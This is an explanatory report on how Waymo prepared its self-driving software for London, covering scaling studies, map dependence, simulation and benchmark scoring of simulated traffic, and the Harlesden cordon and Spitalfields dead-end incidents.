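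The researchers scored the predictions with cross-entropy loss, which is lower for better predictions. For a single step, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the movement that actually happened. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, and 50% gives 0.69.

They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using seven different budgets of computing power. For the best model at each budget, the loss followed this relation:

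L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

C is the amount of computing used in training, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as C grows. L∞ is the loss that remains however much computing is added. Some of it may reflect unpredictability on the road, since no model can predict with certainty which way a pedestrian will turn. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset and simplified inputs also contributed.

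The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of training examples to C^0.44, where C is the computing power used for training. With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were roughly 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which is useful in a car because smaller models respond faster.

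A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving, because small mistakes can carry a car into situations that its training data does not cover. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted the models to follow a route and ran them in a simulator where some of the other road users could react. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell as the computing power used for training increased. The researchers acknowledge that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a firm law for these driving results.

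The study supports Waymo's strategy of training larger models on more data. It doesn't measure performance in an unseen city, because the researchers did not set one aside for testing. The fitted values of a, b and L∞ describe the mixture of roads in Waymo's dataset. London could have its own curve, with a higher starting loss, slower improvement or a higher minimum loss. More American data would help in London only to the extent that the two places share driving patterns. Measuring that benefit would require training models of several sizes without London data and testing all of them in London.

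One smaller experiment does bear on how much driving data Waymo needs to adapt to a new city. The researchers trained models only on the paths of other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, then tested them on the paths of the cars themselves. The models still predicted these reasonably well. Ten miles of observed paths were about as useful for training as two to three miles driven by people in Waymo's cars. This suggests that when a specialist manually drives a test car through Hackney, the system can learn from both the specialist and the surrounding road users. But the observed road users were all near a Waymo car, so data from other sources might be less useful.

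Even if Waymo had driven 100,000 miles manually in London before April, that would be less than 2% of the mileage in the scaling study. If the software drove competently that spring, most of its skill must have come from training elsewhere, with adjustments from London data and simulation. This is some evidence of transfer, though it doesn't show how large the initial gap was.

### Which parts should carry over

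Waymo has not published a breakdown of what it changed for London. The division below follows from what each part does.

| Part | What should carry over | What needs local work in London |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and onboard computer | Measurement of distance, speed, colour and sound | Very little while the cars are the same |
| High-definition map | Methods of making it and locating the car | The map itself, including British features such as box junctions and timed bus lanes |
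| Siren detection | Microphones and the method of finding a sound's direction | Recordings of British sirens |
| Fast perception | Shapes and movements of people, cycles and vehicles | Examples of British signals, signs and road markings |
| Vision-language model | General knowledge of unusual events, such as fires | Examples of local emergency scenes, gestures and roadworks |
| Prediction and path choice | How people and vehicles move and avoid each other | Training on left-hand traffic and local customs |
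| Validation layer | Physical limits, such as stopping distances | British traffic law |
| Steering and braking control | Nearly everything | Checks on local road surfaces |

Engineers can inspect maps and rules directly. For example, they can look up whether a bus lane operates on Sundays and correct the entry. Mistakes about local driving customs are harder to find in a neural network, because no single number in it represents how long a London driver will wait before losing patience. Engineers have to find these mistakes by watching the system drive, then retrain it with more examples.

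New training for London may also affect the cars in Phoenix. Panigrahi told Koopman that Waymo trains its models on data from its global fleet. If one model serves every city, engineers have to check that training it on British driving has not made it drive worse in American cities. Separate models would avoid this problem but lose some of the benefit of varied data.

In 一凡's account of an interview, Dolgov says that generalisation is improving but that new cities still need customisation, data collection and validation. Video Highlight's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, a summary of another interview, describes the core technology as ready for London or Tokyo, with more specialised work remaining. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that "generalizing very well" did not mean the software could drive in London without local work.

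### Left-hand traffic

Switching from driving on the right to driving on the left makes no difference to lidar, and the map can easily record the direction of every lane. It is harder to tell whether the prediction model uses that information.

The models in the scaling study received a direction for every road segment. On American two-way streets, however, oncoming traffic is almost always on the left, so a model could predict well from either the direction data or the side of the road a vehicle is on. Training would give it little reason to prefer the direction data, which still works in London. One-way streets help a little, since traffic on the left there goes the same way as the car, but they contain no oncoming traffic on the right.

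Waymo began testing in Tokyo, where traffic keeps left as it does in Britain, in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo could therefore have trained its software on left-hand driving before the software took control in London. If so, good results in London would be weaker evidence that US training alone carries over to British roads.

Engineers can also make artificial data for left-hand traffic by mirroring American scenes. This is easy with the simplified inputs of the scaling study, because engineers only need to reverse the sign of each sideways coordinate. Mirroring camera images works less well because it also reverses the writing on signs. In either case, engineers would have to remove manoeuvres that are illegal in Britain, such as the left turn on red that results from mirroring an American right turn on red. Waymo has not said whether it uses this method.

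The validation layer needs changing too. If it still treated the left side of a two-way road as the wrong side, it would block good paths. Engineers should notice that error quickly, but a rule that wrongly allowed a rare manoeuvre could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Two cars on a narrow street

When an oncoming car appears between two rows of parked vehicles, most of the measuring should carry over. In the earlier example, parked cars left 3.5 metres for traffic, and lidar can measure that width as well in London as in San Francisco. A car 2.1 metres wide driving down the middle would have 0.7 metres to spare on each side.

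Deciding who goes first depends more on local behaviour. It helps to predict both cars' movements together. The other driver might slow down while the Waymo car continues, or keep going while the Waymo car pulls in. A model that predicted each car separately might combine these outcomes and predict that both cars go or both wait.

The scaling study shows how a system can turn such predictions into a decision. At each step of the simulation, the model generated 128 possible plans for its own car. The researchers gave each plan a score, and the lowest score won:

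score = average distance from the other plans − α × (progress − average progress)

The first term favours a plan that resembles many of the others. The second rewards progress and is weighted by α, so a larger α makes the car more assertive.

Suppose that 70 of the plans wait for the oncoming car and 58 go first. Plans of the same type are nearly identical, while a waiting plan and a going plan are 10 metres apart on average and 20 metres apart at the end. The average distance to the full set of plans is then 4.5 metres for a waiting plan and 5.5 for a going plan, so the car waits if α is zero. Going first gets a bonus of 20α relative to waiting, so the car goes first once α exceeds about 0.047.

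Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted α by comparing each model's progress with that of human drivers in the same scenarios. A value that matches drivers in Phoenix may make the car too timid or too pushy in Hackney. Waymo could adjust α using the manual London drives, but the model would also need to assign the right probabilities to what British drivers will do, because an accurate α doesn't correct wrong predictions. The scoring rule comes from a research experiment, and the cars on the road may use a different one, though any planner needs some way to weigh progress against waiting.

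The validation layer then has to check the result. If it used American clearances, it might block a gap that London drivers use every day, but allowing smaller clearances everywhere could let the car pass too close to a cyclist. The acceptable gap depends on speed and on what is beside the car, so this part may need careful local testing even though the physics is the same as in the US.

### The dispute over maps

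Waymo describes its map as a "prior", meaning information the system has before it senses the scene. The map helps when spray or a parked lorry hides a road marking, and it frees the onboard computer to process what has changed. It also gives the system a second source of information. If the sensors missed one stop line in 1,000, the map omitted one in 1,000, and these errors were independent, both would miss the same line in only one case in a million.

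The two sources will sometimes disagree. Stopping whenever either one shows a stop line would be cautious, but it would cause needless stops where workmen have removed the line. With lane positions there may be no obviously cautious choice, because following an old map could take the car into roadworks, while following a misread temporary marking could take it into oncoming traffic.

Critics argue that this reliance on maps makes Waymo's system brittle and slow to expand. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, considered the approach flawed because the maps need constant updating, according to InsideEVs. He also called Waymo's technology "fragile", pointing out that it worked only in an area of 50 square miles at the time. Wayve makes a similar case against relying on high-definition maps. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* credits Wayve's approach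 with allowing it to deploy in hundreds of cities without them. Those deployments are good evidence that a car can drive in many places without such maps, but weaker evidence that it can do so reliably enough to need no human ready to take over.

Dolgov replies that Waymo doesn't expect its maps to be perfect. In Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis*, from 2024, he said that its cars drove through altered construction zones hundreds or even thousands of times a day, and that mapping was not a significant factor in the company's expansion. Waymo now treats the map as another input, like a sensor, and updates it using AI. The World Decoder can produce high-definition maps, so Waymo relies less on people to draw lanes by hand.

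Understanding AI roughly estimated that mapping all 43,000 lane-miles of road in the San Francisco metropolitan area would cost about $2 million, assuming $50 per lane-mile. Oladimeji and colleagues count 9,212 miles of road in London. If these average two lanes, mapping them at the same rate would cost about $900,000. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be modest compared with the "tens of millions of pounds" that Waymo says it is investing in its London operations and facilities.

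The driving need not take long either. Covering every London road three times in each direction would take about 55,000 miles, ignoring the extra distance between roads. Two dozen cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could do that in just over three weeks. In April, Waymo reported manual mileage of the same order of magnitude, though that driving served other purposes and Waymo is not testing in every borough. Checking the maps may take longer than recording them.

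The strongest objections to maps, more than their initial cost, are probably that Waymo can expand only as fast as it can map and validate new streets, and that its cars may depend on local information that a more general system could work out for itself. Tesla uses some map data too, as Understanding AI's writer noticed when a Tesla displayed lanes hidden behind a high wall. The companies differ in how detailed their maps are and in how well their cars can drive when the map is missing or wrong.

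Waymo's claim that detailed maps make its system safer is plausible but unmeasured in public, because its two accounts of its AI give no figures comparing performance with different maps. A direct test would be to run the same version of the Waymo Driver on the same London streets with its full map, an outdated map and only a basic navigation map. The differences in performance would show how much of its ability comes from local preparation.

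## How does Waymo use simulation to prepare for a new city?

Waymo ran its driving software in a computer model of London before using it on the city's roads. Mistakes in simulation hurt nobody, and engineers can repeat a difficult situation as often as they need. The simulation is more useful the more closely its streets, and especially the people on them, resemble the real ones.

### What Waymo disclosed about its simulated London

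Waymo devoted one sentence of its April announcement to this "simulated London environment", saying that manual driving had made training there possible. Unlike testing, training changes how the software drives. Waymo presumably used recordings from the manual driving in the simulation.

Waymo did not say how much of London the simulation covered, how many miles the software drove in it, what determined how the simulated Londoners behaved, or how well the results matched what happens on real roads. Research published by its staff and the company's general accounts of its simulator show which methods it has, but not which ones it used for London.

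Waymo's teams in London and Oxford, which it calls its first international engineering hubs, work on large-scale simulation. The Oxford hub began with Latent Logic, a company Waymo bought in 2019. According to the University of Oxford, Latent Logic simulated motorists, cyclists and pedestrians using imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying recorded behaviour. Waymo has not said whether the London and Oxford teams built the simulated London.

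### Replaying a recorded drive

In the simplest kind of simulation, engineers take a test car's recording of the scene around it and feed it to a new version of the software. This works well for testing perception, because recognising something doesn't change what happens next. For example, engineers can check whether the new version recognises a flashing amber light at a pelican crossing.

Replay becomes misleading once the software drives differently from the person in the recording. Suppose a specialist drove at a steady 20 mph and the simulated car drives at 19. After 8 seconds it is 3.6 metres behind its recorded position. A van that followed 5 metres behind the real car repeats its recorded movements, so it hits the simulated car after about 11 seconds, whereas a real van driver would have slowed down slightly. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely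 indifferent to your actions".

Replay can also make bad driving look safe. In a recording from a narrow street, for example, the specialist may have gone first while the oncoming driver waited. If the new software approaches much faster and later than the specialist did, the replayed driver still waits. In reality, that driver might have kept going, leaving the two cars nose to nose.

In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) call the growing difference between the recorded and simulated car "pose divergence". They found that replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones because they never deviate from their route for anyone.

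The sensor data has a similar problem. If the simulated car pulls two metres to the left, the software needs camera images from a position where no camera has been. Engineers can rebuild a scene from recorded images, for example with 3D Gaussian splats, which represent the scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new angles. But a cyclist who was hidden behind a parked van during the recording will be missing from the rebuilt scene.

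### Letting the traffic react

Engineers can also change a recording, for example by speeding up the oncoming car, adding a cyclist or turning a dry afternoon into a wet night. Waymo's 2025 account of its AI describes using text prompts to set the weather and time of day, and separate controls for road users and traffic lights. However, if the other road users still follow fixed paths, they won't react to what the Waymo car does, just as in the original recording.

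Closed-loop simulation removes this weakness by letting everyone react:

1. The simulator places all the road users where they were at some moment in a recording.
2. The Waymo Driver chooses its next movement.
3. Another model chooses the next movement of each of the other road users, based on the same scene.
4. The simulator moves everyone forward by a fraction of a second, and the process repeats from step 2 with the new scene.

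At ten updates a second, simulating a 20-second encounter with an oncoming car on a narrow street takes 200 updates, and the other driver can change their mind at any of them.

Waymo uses this loop for reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. It might gain points for getting through a street and lose them for a collision. Over many attempts, it shifts towards choices that score well. The simulated drivers must react to the software, because it can't learn when to go first if their decisions never change.

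Simulating what every sensor would detect takes a lot of computing, so many simulators represent road users only by their positions, sizes and speeds. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of this kind from Applied Intuition, which makes software for vehicle developers. On one server-grade graphics processor, it calculates 1.3 million road-user movements a second. Simulators that draw realistic images produce only tens of frames a second. Waymo combines the two approaches, using compact descriptions of the scene to simulate at scale and generating sensor data from them.

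### The Waymo World Model

Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026 to generate the sensor data for simulated drives (Waymo, 2026). A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, including in response to the actions of someone moving through it. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates photorealistic 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can produce scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

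Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the Waymo car drives, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can alter the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. Or they can describe the scene they want in words. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where a reconstruction would not, because the model generates whatever the original cameras missed.

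The model can also turn ordinary dashcam or phone videos into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples come from Norway, Utah and Death Valley, but videos from London drivers could in principle let Waymo simulate streets and incidents that its own cars never recorded. These videos contain no lidar measurements, so the model would have to estimate distances.

Longer scenes are harder to simulate because keeping the quality stable takes more computing as the simulation goes on. Waymo's example of a long scene is "negotiating passage in a narrow lane", which is an everyday event in London. Waymo developed a more efficient version of the model for such scenes.

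Waymo's announcement offered videos and interactive 3D scenes as evidence of realism, but no scores. The scenes look impressive to a person, but the software also has to detect a generated pedestrian at about the same distance as a real one. Waymo could check this by recreating scenes it has recorded and comparing the detections in both versions. People could also easily miss some errors. For example, a generated London traffic light that went straight from red to green might look normal to an American engineer, but it would give the software no practice with red and amber together.

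Waymo says the model helps it expand to more places. It has not said whether it used the model for London.

### Making simulated road users behave like real ones

Simulated drivers can follow hand-written rules. In the widely used Intelligent Driver Model, a car sets its speed according to its distance from the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. Montali and colleagues consider such drivers "overly accommodating". Software trained among them might learn that other cars will always let it in.

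The usual alternative is to train a model to imitate recorded traffic by predicting each road user's next movement from the current scene. Small errors can lead such a model into situations its training data does not cover, as in Waymo's scaling study. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model further in closed loop, where it learns to recover from its own mistakes.

Recordings also leave out some of the reasons for people's behaviour. If a driver ahead of the test car brakes for a cyclist hidden from the car's sensors by a parked van, the recording shows a driver stopping for no visible reason, and a model may learn that drivers sometimes do this. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* by training a second model to judge possible movements using the whole simulated scene.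 Their method cut collisions by 31.2% and traffic violations by 33.2%. Streets lined with parked vehicles probably produce many of these gaps, so the problem may be worse in London than in cities with wider views.

Even good simulated drivers crash far too often. On Waymo's public benchmark, Wang and colleagues' starting model had a collision rate of 4.7% in simulations only 8 seconds long. Software trained among such drivers might become too cautious, because it would have to guard against mistakes people seldom make.

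### How researchers score realism

Waymo launched that benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, in 2023. Researchers receive 1.1 seconds of real traffic data and produce 32 simulations of how up to 128 road users move over the next 8 seconds. The score measures how likely the real outcome was according to those simulations.

It covers nine features of each road user's behaviour. Four describe movement, such as speed and acceleration. Three concern other road users: the distance to the nearest object, the time to a possible collision and whether a collision occurs. The other two are the distance to the edge of the road and whether the road user leaves it. For each feature, the scoring sorts the simulated values into bins and finds pₜ, the share of them that fall in the same bin as the real value at time t. Over T moments, the score for the feature is:

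m = exp((1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

The overall score is a weighted average of the nine. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road counted double.

Suppose a real car spent half the clip at 10 mph and half at 20 mph. If the simulated car spent 80% of its time at 10 mph and 20% at 20 mph, its speed score would be √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. If all 32 simulations copied the real car exactly, the score would still be only √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. The score is this low because the calculation pools all the moments in a clip, so that a simulated driver doesn't lose points for braking a second earlier than the real one. For the same reason, an exact copy of the real traffic scored 0.722 overall in 2023 instead of 1.

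| Simulated traffic | Version of the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 2023 | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and direction | 2023 | 0.287 |
| Best entry in 2023 | 2023 | 0.645 |
| Exact copy of the real traffic | 2023 | 0.722 |
| SUMO | 2024 | 0.653 |
| RLFTSim | 2025 | 0.787 |

*Results from different versions are not directly comparable.*

*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports the figure for SUMO, a simulator whose drivers follow hand-written rules. In *RLFTSim* (2026), Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues took a model that already imitated recorded traffic and trained it further with a reward based on the realism score. The resulting model, RLFTSim, scored 0.7867, up from 0.7824 and just above the 0.7861 of the next best model in their comparison.

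Such small differences could mean that simulated traffic is almost as realistic as the data allows, but Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the levelling-off may partly reflect weaknesses in the score. One weakness is that an average can hide a serious error in an uncommon situation. If meetings on narrow streets made up 1% of the clips and a model's score on them fell by 0.4, its overall score would drop by only 0.004, about as much as RLFTSim gained from its extra training.

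The challenge's clips come from American roads, so a high score doesn't show that a model can imitate British drivers. In the 2023 version, simulations included only road users who were visible at the start, so a pedestrian hidden behind a van could never step out. Montali and colleagues planned to add road users who appear partway through in a later version. They also noted that the data contains few examples of the rarest and most dangerous driving.

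### What simulation adds to 50,000 miles

Suppose that once every 100,000 miles on average, a Waymo car in London meets an oncoming driver who starts to give way on a narrow street, then accelerates into the gap. If these events are independent, Waymo's cars would have a 61% chance of recording none in 50,000 miles, a 30% chance of recording one and a 9% chance of recording more.

If the cars do record one such event, engineers can create many variants of it in simulation. Combining 10 speeds for the oncoming car, 8 starting distances, 5 street widths and 5 kinds of light and weather gives 10 × 8 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 variants. Meeting the event 2,000 times on the road would take 200 million miles. Waymo's entire US fleet would need nearly a year to drive that far at its April rate of just over 4 million miles a week.

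Engineers can learn a great deal from those variants about how the software handles this kind of driver, but nothing about how common such drivers are. One event in 50,000 miles is compatible with a true rate between about once in 9,000 miles and once in 2 million miles (95% confidence interval). The variants are also much less diverse than 2,000 real encounters because they are all based on the same street and the same driver.

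To estimate the risk on the road from simulated failures, engineers must also assume how often each variant occurs in real life. If the software fails in 40 of the 2,000 variants, or 2%, and all the variants are equally likely, it would fail once in 5 million miles. But if the failures all involve fast oncoming cars, and those variants are five times as common in London as the engineers assumed, the software would fail in 10% of real events, or once in a million miles. Running more simulations would not correct this error.

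If the cars record no such event, which is the likeliest outcome, engineers have to invent one or adapt an American recording.

### London drivers with American habits

A model that learns mostly from American recordings could reproduce London's streets correctly but simulate people who behave as they do in US cities. Reinforcement learning would then adapt the driving software to that behaviour.

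In the earlier example of two cars on a narrow street, the automated car lost about 2.4 seconds by pulling into a space. Suppose that trying to go first causes no delay if the other driver gives way, but an 8-second delay if that driver keeps coming and the automated car has to back up. If simulated drivers give way 80% of the time, the average delay from trying to go first is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 seconds, so the software learns to do it. If real London drivers give way only 50% of the time, the average delay is 4 seconds and pulling in would be better. The software would still try to go first, which would lead to a standoff in half of these meetings. If real drivers were more willing to give way than simulated ones, the software would learn to give way too often.

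The driving model and the simulator share a foundation model, so they could share the same error about how Londoners drive. If the Waymo Driver wrongly predicted that oncoming drivers would give way, the simulated drivers might also give way, and testing in that simulator would not expose the mistake.

Some research suggests that local habits matter less than this objection implies. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), Wang, Rahmani and colleagues moved a simple driving model from Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. At first, cars using the model reached their destinations in 42% of short simulated trips. After copies of the model practised with each other on Singapore's map, with basic facts such as speed limits but no recordings of Singapore drivers, the success rate rose to between 87% and 94%, depending on the version. Whiteson, a co-founder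 of Latent Logic, co-wrote the paper, and a Waymo grant funds its lead author.

Most of the improvement came from following the roads correctly. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36% of trips to 0.9%. In the main tests, however, the same model controlled every moving vehicle, so the cars mostly encountered others that drove the same way. The tests therefore measure how well the model adapts to Singapore's streets much better than how well it adapts to the way people drive there. The researchers acknowledge that a map alone doesn't capture local driving culture.

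Another answer to the objection is to make simulated drivers so varied that real Londoners fall within the range. TerraZero trains without recordings of human driving and varies the goals, sizes and handling of its road users from one run to the next. Wu and colleagues found that the resulting models drove about equally well whichever maps they had trained on, and learned to keep left without explicit instruction. But the safety part of that comparison used replayed traffic, which could not react to the car.

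Preparing for every kind of driver may also make a car hesitant. On a separate benchmark of unusual situations, TerraZero's model scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that would be its fault, but only 67.1 for progress along its route. On a London side street, a car that waited for every possible oncoming driver would be safe but might never get through.

### What local recordings can correct

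Data collected in London can replace American driving habits in the simulation with measured local ones, at least for common situations. If a test car meets an oncoming driver on a narrow street once every 20 miles, 50,000 miles would give 2,500 meetings, enough to estimate how often London drivers give way to within about 2 percentage points. How often they give way probably depends on speed, who is nearer a gap and whether anyone is waiting behind. Splitting the meetings equally into 25 types would leave 100 of each, with a margin of about 10 points, which is still precise enough to tell 80% from 50%.

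Engineers could then continue training the simulated drivers on the London recordings. A similar approach has worked for simulated pedestrians. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes how further training adapted them to a place where traffic was slower and lighter and drivers gave way more readily.

Waymo could check its simulated London traffic against London recordings kept out of training. It would need to compare particular behaviours, such as how often drivers give way, as well as overall realism. There would be too few recordings of events that happen once in 100,000 miles for either training or checking, so in the most unusual situations the behaviour of simulated Londoners would still be based on American examples or engineers' assumptions.

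Before it starts any fully autonomous operations, Waymo runs the same software in simulation and on a test track and compares the results, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). This can show whether the simulated car brakes and steers like the real one. It is less useful for checking local driving habits, because the other drivers on a test track are following a plan.

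In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo wrote that neither simulation nor actual driving could by itself justify a decision to go driverless. In its 2025 account, it added that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can reproduce everything the system encounters when it is in full control of the car.

This is partly because people respond to how a car is driven. The manual recordings show how Londoners behaved towards a car with a human driver, who could hesitate, wave or edge forward, but not how they would respond to the software's timing and choice of position. Waymo began to collect that information only when the software took control on public roads.

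## What did Waymo do on London's roads, and what happened there?

Waymo put test cars on London's public roads in December 2025, two months after announcing its plans. People drove them through the winter. In spring 2026 the software began driving, with a safety driver at the wheel. The latest public reports describe no further stage.

### Cars, area and miles

In October 2025, Waymo named Moove as its partner for running the London fleet. The tests were to start with a small number of cars in a 259 km² (100 square mile) area, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (2025). That is about a sixth of Greater London.

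Waymo marked the cars' arrival by posting a picture of an electric Jaguar I-Pace passing the zebra crossing on Abbey Road. Highways News' *Waymo announces 19 London Boroughs (and the City of London) as testing* described the post and the test area. If both descriptions of the area are right, Waymo is testing in only parts of the 19 boroughs, since three of them (Ealing, Redbridge, and Barking and Dagenham) together cover 148 km².

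Waymo's London fleet grew from about 24 cars in late January to 100 by the spring. *Autonomous Passenger Vehicles in London* (2026), a call for evidence from the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, gives the figure of 100. The Assembly puts Waymo's US fleet at over 3,000, about 30 times as large.

| Period | Who controlled the cars | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No London driving yet | Planned area of 100 square miles |
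| December 2025 to spring 2026 | Trained human drivers | About 24 cars in January; "tens of thousands" of manual miles by mid-April |
| Spring 2026 onwards | The software, with a safety driver | 100 cars; no published autonomous mileage |

Waymo's latest public mileage figure for London is the "tens of thousands" of miles it reported in April, all driven manually. To cover 50,000 miles between early December and mid-April, 24 cars would have had to average only about 16 miles a day each. In the US, Waymo's cars average roughly 190 autonomous miles a day each, and the whole fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours.

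We can only guess at the autonomous mileage. A fleet of 100 cars driving every day from mid-April to early December would have covered about 380,000 miles at 16 miles a day each, or 2.4 million at 100 miles a day. The fleet may have changed since the spring, and safety drivers will have driven some of those miles themselves. Even the lower figure would exceed the 300,000 miles needed in the earlier invented example to detect an intervention rate 50% higher than in the US, so Waymo may well know by now whether its software still drives worse in London than in US cities.

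Waymo has missed its early targets for the launch. Road.cc reported that Waymo said at an event at the London Transport Museum that it hoped to have the taxis running by September. The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* reported a target of the fourth quarter. Popa gives a timetable of a passenger pilot in April and a commercial service in September. The delay is weak evidence about the software, because the official approvals were also incomplete.

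### What each stage supplied

Waymo tested its system on a closed course after arriving in Britain, but gave no dates, location or results. On such a course, engineers can repeat the same event many times, such as a car pulling out from the right, without endangering anyone. They can also check basic left-hand driving before the software drives in real traffic.

Manual driving supplied the data for the map, and the season may have mattered. Highways News' *Spitalfields residents being regularly woken by ‘lost’ Waymo vehicles* reported that Hugh Brennan, the chief transport adviser to Westminster's council, warned the council in March that automated cars might "behave unexpectedly" if leaves hid a road sign. Most of Waymo's manual driving took place while the trees were bare, which is a good time to record signs for a map. But winter recordings contain few examples of signs half covered by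 leaves, so the software would have to learn to handle those from summer driving or simulation.

The cars also recorded how other people drove and how long each road took to drive. Panigrahi told Koopman that Waymo was using these times to model how much traffic each road can carry. The model helps the system choose routes and estimate arrival times, but it doesn't improve how the car passes cyclists.

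Waymo also says the early miles provided "a baseline of context", but doesn't explain the phrase. One likely use is to compare the software with the specialists who drove the same streets. Suppose the specialists average 30 minutes on a route and brake hard twice per 100 miles. If the software averages 38 minutes and brakes hard six times per 100 miles, it is probably too hesitant and detecting some hazards late. This comparison needs no US data, but it measures the software against Waymo's own trained drivers, who may drive more carefully than ordinary Londoners.

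Before its software had driven on London's public roads, Waymo could know how it would behave there only from simulation, recordings and the closed course. Even so, Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told Sky News in January that "in the UK, our pedestrian behaviour is tested and proven", citing the company's experience with pedestrians in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other US cities. That experience is relevant, but it does not show that the software had been tested in the UK.

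Supervised driving finally showed how the software and Londoners respond to each other, but not how the software serves passengers, because the tests carried none. Panigrahi told Koopman that people going to a pub sometimes want to get out at the door and sometimes a block away, depending on how busy it is. Waymo can rehearse such stops without passengers, but it won't learn what London passengers ask for until it carries them.

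Panigrahi said Waymo would begin the service with a few cars in part of the 100-square-mile test area and expand slowly. Waymo could leave out streets where the software does badly, so a successful launch would not show that the system can drive everywhere in that area.

### The police cordon in Harlesden

On Wednesday 22 April, eight days after Waymo announced supervised driving, one of its cars drove through "Do Not Cross" tape on Harlesden High Street, where police were investigating a double stabbing. The car stopped, officers spoke to a person inside, and the car reversed away, according to Elliott in *'Driverless’ taxi crashes into London crime scene as detectives probe double stabbing*.

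Elliott's article described the car as "fully autonomous" and seemingly unaware of the police lights, but it also included Waymo's account that a person was driving in manual mode. Waymo apologised and said that the driver had been suspended, and that in automated mode the car would have identified the danger and stopped.

The Brent Green Party still called for an immediate suspension of automated vehicle trials in Harlesden. According to TaxiPoint, the party said the incident highlighted "unsolved risks" in the technology, even if the car was in manual mode.

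If the car was in manual mode, as Waymo says, the incident is not evidence about how the software drives in London. The suspension fits Waymo's account, but there is no independent public record of which mode the car was in. The incident still raises a question about the specialists who supervise the software, because one who misses a police cordon while driving manually might also miss a mistake by the software.

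Waymo's prediction that the software would have stopped needs its own evidence. Elliott mentions two American cases that weaken it. In February a driverless Waymo car ended up at a crime scene in Atlanta where two officers had been shot, and in December 2025 another carried a passenger through a police standoff in Los Angeles. British police tape adds a difficulty because it is usually blue and white, while American tape is usually yellow. Waymo could test its prediction by running the software on the car's recording of the approach, provided the sensors were on, but it has not published such a test.

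The case also shows that incident counts can be a misleading measure of how well automated cars drive. A database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists it as an AI incident under the title *Waymo Autonomous Taxi Disrupts London Crime Scene During Testing*. The AI-generated entry states that a human was driving and attributes the event to human error, so including it in such a count would hold a human's mistake against the automated system.

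### The dead end in Spitalfields

Elder Street is a narrow, cobbled street on the edge of the City, and a metal barrier closes one end. In May, residents complained that Waymo cars kept driving up to the barrier at night and backing out with a loud alarm. NDTV, summarising a report in The Times, said the noise woke families at 4 am. Many of the houses are in a conservation area and may not have modern double glazing.

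One resident, Jenny Black, asked a safety driver why he had ignored the signs for a dead end. He reportedly replied that he had to let the car drive itself so that he could correct its mistakes, and that it was his first day. If so, the software was driving on at least that visit.

Waymo said it wanted to validate its technology on roads across the city and had limited its cars' ability to use Elder Street. But the visits continued into June. Highways News reported a spokesman's explanation that the cars had been able to use a connecting road, also with a dead end, and then had to "initiate multipoint turns to exit". Waymo blocked its cars from more roads nearby.

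Panigrahi told Koopman that the cars were collecting data and that few people would ever order a taxi from that street. He said Waymo had enough data from the area and was now avoiding it.

Residents and newspapers described the cars as lost, which would mean that the map or the route planner was wrong. A route planner usually looks for the route with the shortest expected travel time. A dead end can't be part of the best route to anywhere else, so a planner would send a car down one only if the map wrongly showed a way through or if someone had chosen that street as a place to visit.

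The repeated visits make the second explanation more likely. If the barrier had been missing from the map, one visit should have been enough to correct it. A program for covering every street, perhaps several times and in different conditions, would send cars back night after night, which fits Panigrahi's account. Waymo may instead have been slow to correct its map, which would be a more worrying fault for a company that relies on maps.

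Whatever the cause, blocking a road changes only the route the planner picks. Suppose a car can reach a point in 40 seconds by Elder Street or in 55 seconds by a side road. When engineers block Elder Street, the planner treats its travel time as infinite and picks the side road. Waymo says its cars did roughly this. The driving model stays the same, so the cars are no better at handling the next narrow dead end.

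A learned skill would help on streets Waymo had not listed. Chris Lloyd, another resident, pointed out that the barrier is clearly visible from the entrance to the street. A car with the skill would recognise the barrier from there, estimate whether it had room to turn, and stay out unless it had a reason to enter. To test this, Waymo could remove the barriers from the map of several similar streets and see what the software does.

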